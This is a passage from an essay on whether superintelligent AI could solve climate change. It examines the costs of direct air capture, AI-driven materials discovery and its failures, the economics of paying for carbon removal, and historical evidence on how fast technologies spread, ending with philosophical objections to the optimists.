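The lowest estimates tend to come from adding up the costs of a design's parts, and the highest from looking at what similar machines have cost. House, Baclig and colleagues took the second approach in *Economic and energetic analysis of capturing CO2 from ambient air* (2011). They found that industrial plants that remove traces of other gases run far from the thermodynamic ideal. They concluded that air capture would probably need more than 400 kilojoules of work per mole of CO2, an efficiency of about 5 percent, and cost on the order of $1,000 per tonne. The American Physical Society's report *Direct Air Capture of CO2 with Chemicals* (2011) estimated $600 or more per tonne for a benchmark system, even with optimistic technical assumptions.

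Supporters of air capture called House's reasoning circular, because the efficiency of machines built for another purpose doesn't limit a machine built for this one. Keith's all-gas design supports their argument about energy. It burns fuel worth about 390 kilojoules per mole of carbon dioxide captured, and a good power station would turn only about half of that energy into work. Keith and colleagues put the total cost at $94 to $232 per tonne, based on quotations from suppliers, about 100 person-years of development and a pilot plant that captured a tonne a day.

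Costs so far have been closer to the pessimists' figures. Stratos reportedly cost about $1.3 billion, or $2,600 for each tonne of yearly capacity. Spread over 30 years at 7 percent interest, that is roughly $210 per tonne even if the plant always runs at full capacity. Capital alone would put Stratos near the top of Keith's range, before energy, staff or storage. Stratos is only one plant, the first of its size, and general inflation accounts for part of the difference. But its cost is consistent with Splitting Infinity's warning that estimates on paper are inherently optimistic, because people overlook major costs until they start building. Al Juaied and Whitmore (2023) expected air capture with storage to cost $400 to $1,000 per net tonne at early full-scale plants, and thought this might fall to $200 to $400 in the 2050s.

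Sievert, Schmidt and Steffen (2024), in *Considering technology characteristics to project future costs of direct air capture*, used a more careful way to project how costs fall. They split each plant into components, gave each one an experience rate based on its characteristics, and then added the costs of integration, energy and operation. Their projections are for the point at which the world can remove a billion tonnes a year:

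| Process | Central estimate ($ per net tonne) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid solvent | 341 | 226–544 |
| Solid sorbent | 374 | 281–579 |
| Lime exposed to the air | 371 | 230–835 |

The third process uses lime that absorbs carbon dioxide outdoors, before a kiln drives the gas off again.

The method gives high figures because some components are already mature. Renewable Carbon's *Cost of direct air carbon capture to remain higher than hoped* explained that compressors, for example, can't get much cheaper. As a hypothetical example, suppose removal costs $1,000 per tonne when the world's capacity is 10,000 tonnes a year. Half of that cost comes from new components, which get 15 percent cheaper each time capacity doubles, and half from mature components, which get 3 percent cheaper. Reaching a billion tonnes a year takes between 16 and 17 doublings, after which the new components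 cost $34 per tonne of removal and the mature ones $302. Nearly all the remaining cost then comes from parts that manufacturers have known how to make for decades. If every component got 15 percent cheaper with each doubling, the total would be $67.

BloombergNEF, a research firm, finds that liquid systems have the lowest cost for a first plant because they can use equipment that suppliers already sell, but this also leaves less to learn from building more of them. These projections might not hold if a superintelligence designed a plant that didn't need the mature parts. Sievert and colleagues projected the costs of known processes, so we can't tell from their work how likely such a design is.

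### Can AI find a better material?

AI could most obviously help by improving the chemistry. Many researchers have looked to metal–organic frameworks, crystals in which carbon-based links join metal atoms into a structure full of tiny pores. Chemists can combine metals and links in far more ways than they could ever test by hand, but calculations can rule out many candidates early. *Intrinsic direct air capture* uses a sorbent's material properties to derive the most carbon dioxide it could capture per unit of energy, much as physicists derive the maximum efficiency of a heat engine.

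Meta and the Georgia Institute of Technology built the largest datasets for this search. Their 2023 OpenDAC project ran about 38 million quantum-mechanical calculations on more than 8,000 frameworks holding carbon dioxide, water or both. They used the data to train neural networks that estimate in moments results that take hours to calculate in full. The 2025 version covers around 15,000 frameworks and adds nitrogen and oxygen. Including water matters because it competes with carbon dioxide for the same places in the pores and ruins many materials that do well in dry gas.

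Such searches can also go wrong. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that chemical engineers, including Berend Smit, rechecked 135 materials that the project had described as binding carbon dioxide strongly and found that none had the stated properties. Databases of these frameworks contain many faulty structures, for example with missing hydrogen atoms. These faults can make a material appear to bind carbon dioxide unusually strongly, so a search for the most extreme values in a large database will tend to find the errors.

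A similar dispute followed two announcements in November 2023. Google DeepMind said that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, including about 380,000 that should be stable. On the same day, a team in Berkeley said that its robotic laboratory, A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri found little evidence that GNoME's predictions included compounds that were new, credible and useful. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed A-Lab's measurements and concluded that it had made no new materials. In their view, about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are mixed more randomly than the software assumed. A-Lab's builders defended the robots' results but accepted that a person could analyse them better.

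GNoME's stability calculations were useful to other researchers, and A-Lab's mistakes came mostly from interpreting X-ray data, which better software could fix, so these results don't show that AI is bad at chemistry. But GNoME predicted only whether a crystal would be stable. A capture company also needs to know whether the material can be made by the thousand tonnes, whether it works in humid air and in cold air, and whether it survives tens of thousands of cycles of heating and cooling in the presence of oxygen.

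How long a filter material lasts can affect the cost of capture more than the properties that searches for new materials usually optimize. Suppose a material costs $10 per kilogram, captures 44 grams of carbon dioxide per kilogram in each cycle and goes through ten cycles a day. If it lasts a year, the operator uses about 6 kilograms of it per tonne captured, at a cost of $62. A new material that captured twice as much per cycle would rank above it in a search for capacity. But if the new material cost $50 per kilogram and failed after three months, the operator would spend about $620 on it per tonne captured.

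AI systems also lack the data to predict lifetimes. Van der Spek and colleagues found no published data on how any capture material degrades over a long period in a pilot or commercial plant. Only about three amine materials had been measured well enough to model in detail even how they take up carbon dioxide and water. A superintelligence could design the missing experiments and speed up ageing with hotter air or more oxygen, but engineers would need some slow tests to check the fast ones. The review also found that no material had yet proved significantly better than the amines in real conditions. New materials do sometimes reach industry, such as CALF-20, a moisture-tolerant framework from the University of Calgary. The chemical company BASF now manufactures it, though for capture from exhaust and not from air.

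### Ten billion tonnes a year

Removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year would offset about a quarter of current emissions. At 2,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne, this would take 20,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly two thirds of the electricity the world now generates. The next table shows the energy cost per tonne for different levels of energy use and electricity prices. The figures are illustrative and treat all the energy as electricity.

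| Energy per tonne (kWh) | At $60 per MWh | At $30 per MWh | At $10 per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $120 | $60 | $20 |
| 1,000 | $60 | $30 | $10 |
| 400 | $24 | $12 | $4 |
| 120 (the minimum) | $7 | $4 | $1 |

If power cost $10 per megawatt-hour, the energy for even today's processes would cost only $20 per tonne of carbon dioxide captured, and a perfect material would save $19 of that. But fusion power might cost about $37 per megawatt-hour even if the reactor were free. The power also has to be clean. If each kilowatt-hour caused 0.4 kilograms of emissions, about what a gas-fired power station produces, a plant that used 2,000 kilowatt-hours to capture a tonne would emit 0.8 tonnes in doing so, and each net tonne removed would cost five times as much.

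Equipment costs are the harder part. If the target is $50 per tonne, with $20 for energy and $10 for transport and storage, $20 is left for capital, staff and materials. Even if all of that went on capital, it would pay for only about $250 of equipment per tonne of yearly capacity, financed at 7 percent over 30 years. Stratos cost about ten times that. Very cheap solar power doesn't solve this, because panels without batteries produce the equivalent of full output for about a quarter of the hours in a year. A plant that ran only then would have roughly four times the capital cost per tonne of one that ran constantly, so capture plants need either equipment cheap enough to stand idle or power that is both cheap and steady.

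The machines would also be very large. In Keith's design, each square metre of air inlet captures 22 tonnes a year, so capturing 10 billion tonnes a year would need about 450 square kilometres of inlet. A wall of inlets 20 metres high would be nearly 23,000 kilometres long, more than halfway round the Earth. Capturing that much would take 20,000 plants the size of Stratos. PV Tech's *Origis brings three 145MW solar projects online in Texas* (2026) reports that Occidental has contracted three large solar farms to help power just that one plant. People have built things on this scale before, such as the world's road network, but over many decades and because they wanted to use them.

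### Who would pay?

Removing 10 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at $50 per tonne would cost $500 billion a year. The world could afford this, since it spends several times as much on oil. But people have to pay for oil to get it, whereas they benefit from carbon dioxide removal even if they don't pay, so each person or country does best if somebody else pays.

Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide, 5 percent of it in one country. The world as a whole gains $150, but if that country pays the full cost, it avoids only $10 of damage and ends up $40 worse off. If every country reasons this way, none of them removes any carbon dioxide, although all of them would be better off if they shared the cost.

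The same problem has already held back the cheaper technology of capturing carbon dioxide at power stations. *Removing Carbon Dioxide* cites a 2011 estimate that 90 percent of American coal-fired power stations could do this for about $60 per tonne, but hardly any did. The article attributes this to private companies having no incentive to capture carbon dioxide if they can emit it for free.

Most buyers so far have been companies buying voluntarily. DT Next's *Nascent market* put all purchases of carbon removal to date, by every method, at $11.9 billion, with Microsoft responsible for 79 percent. In April 2026 Microsoft told partners that it was pausing new purchases, which left hundreds of start-ups without their main customer. Its staff gave financial reasons in at least one case, according to Haufe's *Microsoft setzt Kauf neuer Emissionsgutschriften aus*. Two months later Google, Anthropic,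 Salesforce and others pledged nearly $1 billion for future credits (Hale 2026, *Google, Anthropic, Salesforce and others pledge nearly $1 billion*). At $50 per tonne, that would pay for removing about 20 million tonnes, which is less than one day's removal at a rate of 10 billion tonnes a year.

Some customers want to use the carbon dioxide. Occidental has signed agreements for about 2 million tonnes a year from natural gas processing plants, starting in 2029, to push more oil out of old fields. American tax credits help pay for the capture, but burning the oil puts carbon dioxide back into the air. Fuel makers could also combine captured carbon dioxide with hydrogen. Splitting Infinity calculates that methane made this way would cost about six times as much as natural gas, even with carbon dioxide at $100 per tonne and very cheap hydrogen. The methane could replace fossil gas, but burning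 it would release the carbon dioxide again, so it would not lower the amount in the air.

Governments can create demand by paying for removal, taxing emissions or requiring polluters to buy credits. Van der Spek and colleagues conclude that direct air capture can grow only with long-term public support of the kind that renewable energy received. That comparison fits the early years but is too hopeful about what follows. Governments subsidized solar panels until they were cheap, and then people bought them to save money. A household or company that pays for carbon removal saves nothing, however low the price, so somebody has to keep paying for as long as the removal continues.

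A low enough price would still help, because fewer payers would have to agree. In the example above, the country would gain by acting alone if removal cost less than $10 per tonne. At the $0.08 per tonne that Freitas imagined for nanotechnology, removing 10 billion tonnes a year would cost $800 million, and a single large company could pay for it.

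## How long do working technologies take to spread?

If engineers built a fusion plant or a carbon capture machine that worked well at a reasonable price, people would still have to build thousands more, in countries with very different incomes and governments. Economists have measured how long earlier technologies took to spread, and the averages range from two years to more than a century.

### Adoption lags across countries

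The standard measurements come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Their paper *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010) found that countries adopted 15 major technologies, from steamships to the internet, an average of 45 years after their invention.

Records seldom show when a country began to use a technology, so researchers have inferred the date from how its use grew later. In their model, use rises steeply at first and then levels off, so a country whose curve is still steep must have started recently. For steam and motor ships, which they date from an American patent of 1788, the method puts adoption at 1813 in the United States, 1868 in Argentina, 1901 in Japan and 1959 in Nigeria.

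The method often fails to produce a usable date. In their 2008 draft, Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 pairings of a country with a technology but got usable dates for only 836. For most of the others, the estimated adoption date was more than ten years before the technology was invented. The draft's average lag of 47 years is well above its median of 35 because ships and railways took about a century to reach half of the countries.

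For the climate, these averages are misleading in both directions. They count every country equally, whereas about ten countries produce two thirds of the world's carbon dioxide, so it matters far more when China adopts a technology than when a small country does. But the lag covers only the time until a country starts using the technology, and replacing its old equipment can take decades more. The sample also leaves out technologies that never spread widely, such as airships.

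Lags have been shrinking for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn found that a technology invented ten years later than another had a lag 4.3 years shorter, and that this trend began long before computers. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extended the method to 31 technologies in 139 countries in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, and found an average lag of 41 years. Their summary puts the average at about 15 years for technologies invented since 2000, and their estimates for mobile networks are shorter.

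Fink and colleagues fitted a trend in which the lag falls by about 1.1 percent for each later year of invention. The energy technologies in the data don't support the conclusion that a fusion plant invented in the 2030s would spread within a decade. For several technologies, the table compares the lag expected from this trend with the average lag they measured.

| Technology | Invention date used | Expected lag (years) | Measured lag (years) |
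|---|---|---|---|
| Solar cells | 1954 | 18 | 56 |
| Kidney transplants | 1954 | 18 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 14 | 37 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 14 |
| Wind turbines | 1978 | 13 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 13 | 6 |

Solar cells, electric cars and wind turbines took roughly two to three times as long to spread as the trend predicts, partly because of the choice of dates. The solar cell of 1954 was far too expensive for ordinary use, so its lag includes decades that researchers and manufacturers spent making it cheaper. If a superintelligence could produce a cheap version at the start, that part of the delay might disappear.

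Fink and colleagues also measured how intensively countries use a technology once they have it. On average, developing economies reach about 53 percent of the level of advanced ones. For mobile phones, Fink and colleagues' estimate works out at 43 percent. The figure for 4G mobile networks is 135 percent, but it counts everyone who lives within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so it overstates the case for the researchers' view that poorer countries can leapfrog richer ones.

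### How fast energy sources grow

*No quick switch to low-carbon energy*, a 2009 commentary in *Nature* by Gert Jan Kramer and Martin Haigh of Shell, plotted the world output of several energy sources, including nuclear power, wind and solar, and proposed two rules. A new source grows about tenfold per decade, or 26 percent a year, until it supplies around 1 percent of the world's energy. After that, its growth slows and becomes roughly linear until the source settles at some share of the market.

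Kramer and Haigh attributed the first rule to the time it takes to train people, build factories and get the first plants working properly. The second follows from how long energy equipment lasts. If a power station runs for 25 to 50 years, only 2 to 4 percent of the stock needs replacing each year, and owners seldom scrap a working plant early. They drew these rules by eye from a handful of cases, so the rules are little more than a useful summary of the twentieth century.

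Solar power has already grown faster than their first rule predicts. World solar output rose from about 32 terawatt-hours in 2010 to more than 2,100 in 2024, or 35 percent a year. In 2024 it supplied about 7 percent of the world's electricity and was still growing fast.

Suppose that one 400-megawatt fusion plant opens in 2033 and runs 90 percent of the time. One percent of the world's energy is about 500 times what that plant would produce. Fusion would reach that share in 2060 at Kramer and Haigh's rate, and in about 2054 at solar's rate. Opening ten plants in 2033 instead of one would move the 2060 date to 2050, so the timing depends heavily on how many plants people are willing to order before the first one has run.

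### Small units and large ones

Solar panels are far smaller than fusion plants, and size seems to affect how fast a technology spreads. In *Granular Technologies to Accelerate Decarbonization*, Wilson, Grubler and colleagues (2020) compared energy technologies from light bulbs and appliances to power stations. They call a technology granular if its units are small and cheap and people can add them one at a time, and lumpy if each unit is a large, expensive project.

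The study measures speed as the time a technology takes to go from 1 percent to 50 percent of its market. Technologies with a lower cost per unit tend to spread faster, but unit cost accounts for only 22 percent of the variation in speed. The reported statistics suggest that the sample was about 35 technologies. Cars are the most striking exception. They are fairly small units, but they spread slowly because people also had to build roads and rearrange towns around them.

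Wilson and colleagues found clearer differences in lifetimes, cost overruns and experience rates. Smaller units wear out sooner, so buyers can switch more often, and unit cost accounts for 80 percent of the variation in lifetime. In data on 350 electricity projects, larger nuclear, hydroelectric and fuel-burning plants tended to have larger cost overruns, while larger solar and wind farms tended to have smaller ones. Experience rates were also higher for small units, though unit size accounted for only a third of the variation.

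Even with equal experience rates, small units would have an advantage over large ones because manufacturers make so many more of them. People have built roughly 600 fission reactors, which is about nine doublings from the first, and several billion solar panels, where 4 billion is 32 doublings. If both got 10 percent cheaper with each doubling, the latest reactor would cost 39 percent as much as the first, and the latest panel about 3 percent.

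Large units can still become cheaper by getting larger. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that bigger plants explain almost three quarters of the fall in the cost of American coal power between 1908 and 1970. They also acknowledge that small units can't replace everything. Long-haul flights and steelworks have no small-scale substitute, and millions of small devices need a grid that somebody must expand and coordinate.

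On this scale, a fusion plant is among the lumpiest things people build. Air capture could count as lumpy or modular. Climeworks assembles its plants from many identical collectors, each about the size of a shipping container, but every plant still needs a pipeline or a well.

### Fission power

Fission is the closest precedent for fusion. By 1957, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States all had reactors supplying a grid. Nuclear power reached about 17 percent of the world's electricity in the mid-1990s, but it now supplies about 9 percent.

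Nuclear power spread very quickly in some places. After the oil price shock of 1973, the French government decided to build reactors as fast as it could. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from about 8 percent in 1974 to about 75 percent in 1990. France had a single state-owned utility, which ordered dozens of similar reactors, and a government that could push them through with little local consent. Large units can therefore spread fast when one organization can make most of the decisions.

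Elsewhere, cost was a major obstacle, though researchers disagree about whether it had to be. Earlier studies had concentrated on the United States and France, where costs rose. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 percent of all those ever built. American costs rose steeply, and reactors still under construction during the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 typically cost nearly three times as much as those finished before it. Costs rose much more slowly in several other countries, and in South Korea they fell by about half between the 1970s and the 2000s. Lovering and colleagues concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive.

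Two of them worked for the Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours nuclear power. In its summary of the study, the institute points out that the best-known earlier analyses covered less than a third of the reactors built worldwide between 1960 and 2010.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) quickly responded with *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, which accused Lovering and colleagues of picking favourable data and ignoring problems with the French figures. It also objected to their use of overnight costs, which exclude interest during construction, as if the plant were built overnight.

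The objection about interest matters a good deal in practice. For two reactors with the same overnight cost, financed at 7 percent with spending spread evenly over construction, interest adds about 15 percent if the reactor takes 5 years to build and about 49 percent if it takes 12. The slower reactor ends up 30 percent more expensive, but a study of overnight costs would treat the two as equal. Overnight costs are therefore a poor guide to what customers paid, but a reasonable way to check whether the reactors themselves were getting more expensive to build, which is what Lovering and colleagues wanted to find out.

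Even if Koomey and colleagues are right, we can't predict what would happen to fusion from the number of countries where costs rose. South Korea's experience suggests that a builder who repeats similar designs without long interruptions can at least keep costs down. But South Korea is one country, and builders in the United States and France did not keep costs down, even though the physics was the same and, in several cases, the designs were closely related.

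Some obstacles had nothing to do with cost. In the 1970s, Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. The plant was paid for and ready to run when 50.5 percent of voters rejected nuclear power in a November 1978 referendum, and it never opened.

### Solar panels

Solar power spread slowly for half a century and then became one of the fastest-spreading technologies. Bell Labs demonstrated a practical silicon cell in 1954, but solar power did not reach 1 percent of the world's electricity until about 2015. It reached 7 percent nine years later.

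The price of solar panels fell from more than $100 per watt in the mid-1970s, in today's money, to about 10 cents in 2024. Over most of this period, the price fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Manufacturers learned to use less silicon and waste less of it, and researchers made cells more efficient. Wilson and colleagues cite an estimate that larger factories account for more than a third of the fall in panel prices between 2001 and 2012.

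None of this would have happened without people who bought panels while they were expensive. The earliest buyers had few alternatives. Satellites couldn't run on coal, and a navigation light on a remote oil platform used so little power that even an expensive panel was cheaper than sending someone to change the batteries. Later, governments created a much larger market. Japan began to subsidize rooftop systems in 1994, and from 2000 German law guaranteed a high price for solar electricity, which electricity customers paid for through their bills. Chinese manufacturers then built factories to supply the German market, and prices fell fast enough for panels to sell without subsidies in much of the world.

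A solar panel is small enough that a customer with an unusual need could buy one. Fusion developers will find it harder to start with such customers, because few of them need 400 megawatts. Developers depend instead on a few very large customers who will pay extra for the first plants, such as the technology companies that have already signed contracts.

### Oral rehydration therapy

Some treatments remain underused even though they cost only a few cents, so cost and size can't be the reason. One of them treats severe diarrhoea, which kills by draining water and salt from the body. Drinking water alone doesn't help enough, because the sick gut absorbs it poorly. In the 1960s, physicians found that sugar helps the gut absorb salt, and that water follows. A parent can therefore treat most cases at home with clean water, salts and sugar.

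The treatment, called oral rehydration therapy, had its most famous success in 1971, when cholera broke out among refugees from the war in Bangladesh. The Indian physician Dilip Mahalanabis ran short of intravenous fluid and gave patients the drink instead. The death rate in his camp fell from around 30 percent to under 4 percent.

More than fifty years after oral rehydration solution was introduced, fewer than half of children with diarrhoea worldwide receive it, even though it needs no licence or loan and hardly anyone opposes it. Diarrhoea still kills more than 400,000 children under five each year.

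In an experiment published in *Science* in 2024, Zachary Wagner and colleagues studied why health care providers in India fail to prescribe oral rehydration salts. They sent actors to more than 2,000 providers in Karnataka and Bihar to pretend they had a sick child at home. Some actors asked for the salts, some asked for an antibiotic and some expressed no preference. Asking for the salts raised the chance of getting them by 27 percentage points, but giving providers a free supply raised it by only about 7 points. The researchers estimated that providers' mistaken belief that patients don't want the salts explained 42 percent of the failure to prescribe them, while shortages and financial incentives explained about 5 percent each.

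The drink prevents dehydration but doesn't stop the diarrhoea, so a worried parent may mistakenly think it isn't working. Bangladesh overcame this by teaching mothers to mix the drink themselves. During the 1980s, the charity BRAC sent workers to about 12 million homes to teach them, and paid the workers according to how much the mothers remembered. Bangladesh now has one of the highest rates of use in the world.

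A fusion plant would not have this problem, since electricity works the same whether or not customers understand where it comes from. Carbon removal might, because the people who pay for it see no change in the weather and have to trust someone else's measurements to know whether it worked.

### Two fast cases

Mobile phones in sub-Saharan Africa are probably the best-known case of fast adoption in poor countries. The region had about 2 mobile subscriptions per 100 people in 2000, about 45 in 2010 and more than 80 by the early 2020s. Landlines never exceeded 2 per 100 people. The mobile figures overstate the number of users because many people have several SIM cards. GSMA, the mobile industry's association, estimated that 44 percent of the population had a mobile subscription in 2023, still a very large change in two decades.

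Several things allowed mobile phones to spread. One tower could serve thousands of people without a wire to each home. Governments sold licences to competing private companies instead of relying on the state telephone monopoly. Prepaid cards let people without a bank account or a steady income buy a few minutes at a time. A phone was also useful from the first day. For example, fishermen could find out the price of fish in the next town before sailing there.

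Solar power in Pakistan spread even faster. According to Ember, the country imported about 17 gigawatts of panels in 2024, roughly double the previous year's total and more than a third of the capacity of all the power stations on its grid. This growth came from grid electricity prices that had more than doubled in about three years, an unreliable supply, and very low prices for Chinese panels, not from a large government programme. If a kilowatt of panels costs $500 to install, produces 1,400 kilowatt-hours a year and replaces electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, it pays for itself in about two and a half years. Households, farmers and factory owners could work this out and install panels without asking anyone's permission.

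Pakistan's utilities still had to pay for power stations they had already contracted, so as richer customers bought less electricity, other customers had to cover more of the bill. In 2025 the government proposed sharply cutting what it paid households for their surplus power.

In both cases, the person who paid got the benefit, the purchase was small, and few people had to approve it. But both were the last stage of a much longer process. Engineers demonstrated a handheld mobile phone in 1973, and Pakistan's solar boom came 70 years after the first silicon solar cell. By then other countries had paid for the expensive early versions and built the factories.

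### Is AI itself spreading faster?

In an influential 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the effects of AI would arrive over decades, even though AI is software and should face fewer obstacles than almost any physical technology because a company can offer it to the whole world within a day. They compare AI to electricity, so "normal" does not mean minor.

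Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, based on the essay of the same name, divides the path from an invention to its effects into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, such as a language model. Companies turn it into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Early users then learn what they can do with the product, and finally people and organizations adapt to it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model does little to raise the limits on the later stages. Adaptation can be especially slow because it may require new laws or the agreement of many organizations.

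In a later article, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) complained that people confuse the release of AI products with their spread. They write that "deployment is not diffusion", where deployment means only that a company has made a capability available, and diffusion means that people use it and change how they work. They report that nearly a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used one on any given day. A survey found that most American doctors use AI, but much of that use is for tasks like transcribing notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024.

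Narayanan and Kapoor also dismiss a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, much faster than Netflix or Facebook. Netflix charged a subscription, and Facebook was useful only once a person's friends had joined, whereas anyone curious could try ChatGPT for free. A year later, they say, it had only about 200 million users. Growth then picked up again, and by October 2025 OpenAI was reporting 800 million weekly users.

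The evidence about thinking models is also now a weaker measure of people's reluctance. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves note that use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. For many people, the main obstacle had been finding the better models in a menu, and automatic selection removed it almost overnight.

Their broader argument doesn't depend on such details. They expect slow effects even if AI capabilities continue to advance rapidly, because AI enters a world already full of technology and regulation. Earlier software has often sped up the easy parts of a job, and what remains is hard for other reasons. American air traffic controllers, for example, still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, although better equipment exists and the harm from delay is obvious.

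In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI spreads slowly where safety is critical and that a capable system may still be unreliable, but thinks they understate how large the effects will be. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely within its own laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers need feedback from real use to make each further advance, which would mean that slow adoption also holds back capability. But if a laboratory can manage without that feedback, a superintelligence could arrive while most firms are still learning to use its predecessors.

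Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers self-improving AI central to the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such systems would still face bottlenecks outside the laboratory that they could not remove by improving their own design. The two concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement succeeds. That concession matters more now that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* also recalled Narayanan saying that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. People could argue at length about whether the agents of late 2026 meet that test.

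### Use, revenue and output

AI's effects look very different depending on what is measured. Revenue has grown extremely fast, and few companies of OpenAI's size have grown as quickly as it has. Its annualized revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, and in September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion.

The number of firms using AI has grown much more slowly. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026. Half of firms will use AI in a little under five years if the share keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in a little under three years if it keeps growing at the same percentage rate. The survey counts a shop with two employees the same as a bank with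 200,000, so it is a better measure of how many organizations have started using AI than of how much work AI does. Existing customers who use AI more heavily probably account for much of the growth in revenue.

Effects on output are harder to find, even in programming, where AI is strongest. According to a September 2026 MIT Sloan article, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent, but releases of finished software by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

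This resembles the project schedule in which instant design saved only a third of the time. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use it. Flat downloads are weaker evidence than they look, because people have limited time for new software, and an improved version of an old program may be worth more to its existing users without attracting new ones. Programmers may also need a few years to reorganize their work around the tools. Factory owners who replaced steam engines with electric motors similarly gained little until they redesigned their buildings to give each machine its own motor, which took decades.

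Software is also easier to deploy than energy technology, because a programmer can release a new version in an afternoon without a permit or any construction. Faster design would probably do even less to increase the number of power stations, at least while people still carry out the later steps.

### Who did the deploying

People carried out those later steps in every case in this record, running the factories, training the workers, teaching the mothers and filling in the applications. If AI systems could do most of this work, as some optimists expect, there would be no close precedent, and an average lag of 45 years would be little guide to how long the steps would take.

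The individual cases are more useful than the average because they show what caused the delays. Much of solar power's delay came from waiting for cheaper panels, and better research and manufacturing might have cut it by decades. BRAC needed ten years and thousands of workers to teach 12 million households. An AI tutor on a phone might do this faster, if parents trusted it. More labour would have made no difference at Zwentendorf, because the plant was already finished when voters rejected it.

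## Is a solution that cannot be implemented a solution?

The Zwentendorf nuclear power station was already built when Austrians voted against it in 1978. Its engineers had solved the problem of building a reactor, but the reactor never supplied Austria with any electricity.

People use the word "solve" in two ways. Someone solves a chess problem by finding the winning moves, even if nobody ever plays them, but the problem of a leaking roof is solved only when the roof stops leaking. Climate change is like the roof, and this is the basis of the main philosophical objection to the optimists. A design that faces insurmountable barriers will never end climate change, so it isn't a solution, however good the engineering, and a superintelligence that produced only such designs would not have solved the problem.

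An optimist could fairly point out that people often call something a solution before anyone uses it. Doctors call oral rehydration an effective treatment, although fewer than half of the children who need it get it. However, Altman promised that "fixing the climate" would become commonplace, and designs alone would not fix it. The critics are right about what the promise means, but they still have to show that the barriers are insurmountable.

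### Clean water for a city

Fukuyama heard an engineer from a leading AI company suggest that advanced AI would soon provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. He objects that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents don't want to pay for a new one. Unionized workers at the water authority fear losing their jobs to automation, and business owners don't want the streets dug up. The finance minister has other priorities and can't raise taxes. In many poor countries, armed gangs also buy water where it is cheap, resell it at extortionate prices and threaten anyone who interferes. Fukuyama concludes that a superintelligent machine might understand all this but would have "no way of overcoming" it.

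His example shows that these cities don't lack knowledge of water engineering. But Phnom Penh, the capital of Cambodia, is evidence against the much stronger claim that nothing could overcome the obstacles. In 1993 its water utility served about a quarter of residents for around ten hours a day and lost 72 percent of its water to leaks and theft. A new director, Ek Sonn Chan, installed meters, disciplined corrupt staff and made powerful customers pay. By his own account, a general once pointed a gun at him for trying. Within about fifteen years, the utility supplied some 90 percent of residents around the clock and lost about 6 percent of its water.

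Ek had foreign aid and government backing, which most water utility directors lack. Fukuyama could also point out that the city succeeded through authority and persistence rather than new knowledge about pipes. But people overcame reluctant payers, dishonest staff and armed men without a superintelligence.

### Must a solution be acceptable to everyone?

*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* makes a more general version of the objection. Its author, Tanya de Villiers-Botha, is a philosopher at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. Her staff page lists the published version as a 2025 chapter in *Computers with Salaries and Cemeteries*, a Springer book on AI ethics.

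De Villiers-Botha argues that a solution to a problem like climate change has to work, be morally acceptable to all, and be found and carried out with limited time and resources. Perhaps no solution meets all these conditions, in which case no amount of intelligence would find one. If one exists, she expects it to be "fiendishly difficult to achieve" even with the necessary intelligence.

She also thinks it would be difficult to build a system that could find it. A superintelligence with every possible mental ability would need so much computing power and time that its answer might come too late for the climate. A more limited system could answer sooner, but its designers might accidentally leave out an ability the problem requires. The worry about speed seems weak. Nobody knows how much computation a superintelligence would need, and a more intelligent system might need less because it would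 waste less time on bad ideas. The worry about missing abilities is more serious, since present AI systems combine great skill in some tasks with odd failures in others.

Her condition that a solution must be acceptable to all is too strict, because people have ended large problems without meeting it. The World Health Organization began an intensified campaign against smallpox in 1967, and the last natural case occurred ten years later. The campaign was effective and quick, and at around $300 million it was affordable. But some people refused vaccination, and vaccinators in parts of South Asia sometimes used force. Even if that force was wrong, the campaign still ended smallpox. In practice, a solution needs the consent only of those who could stop it, though one determined government or court can be enough to stop a power station.

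De Villiers-Botha's suggestion that there may be no solution is harder to dismiss. She doesn't claim to have shown that none exists, and she hasn't. But the optimists are the ones making a prediction, and they haven't shown that a solution exists.

### Four senses of "can"

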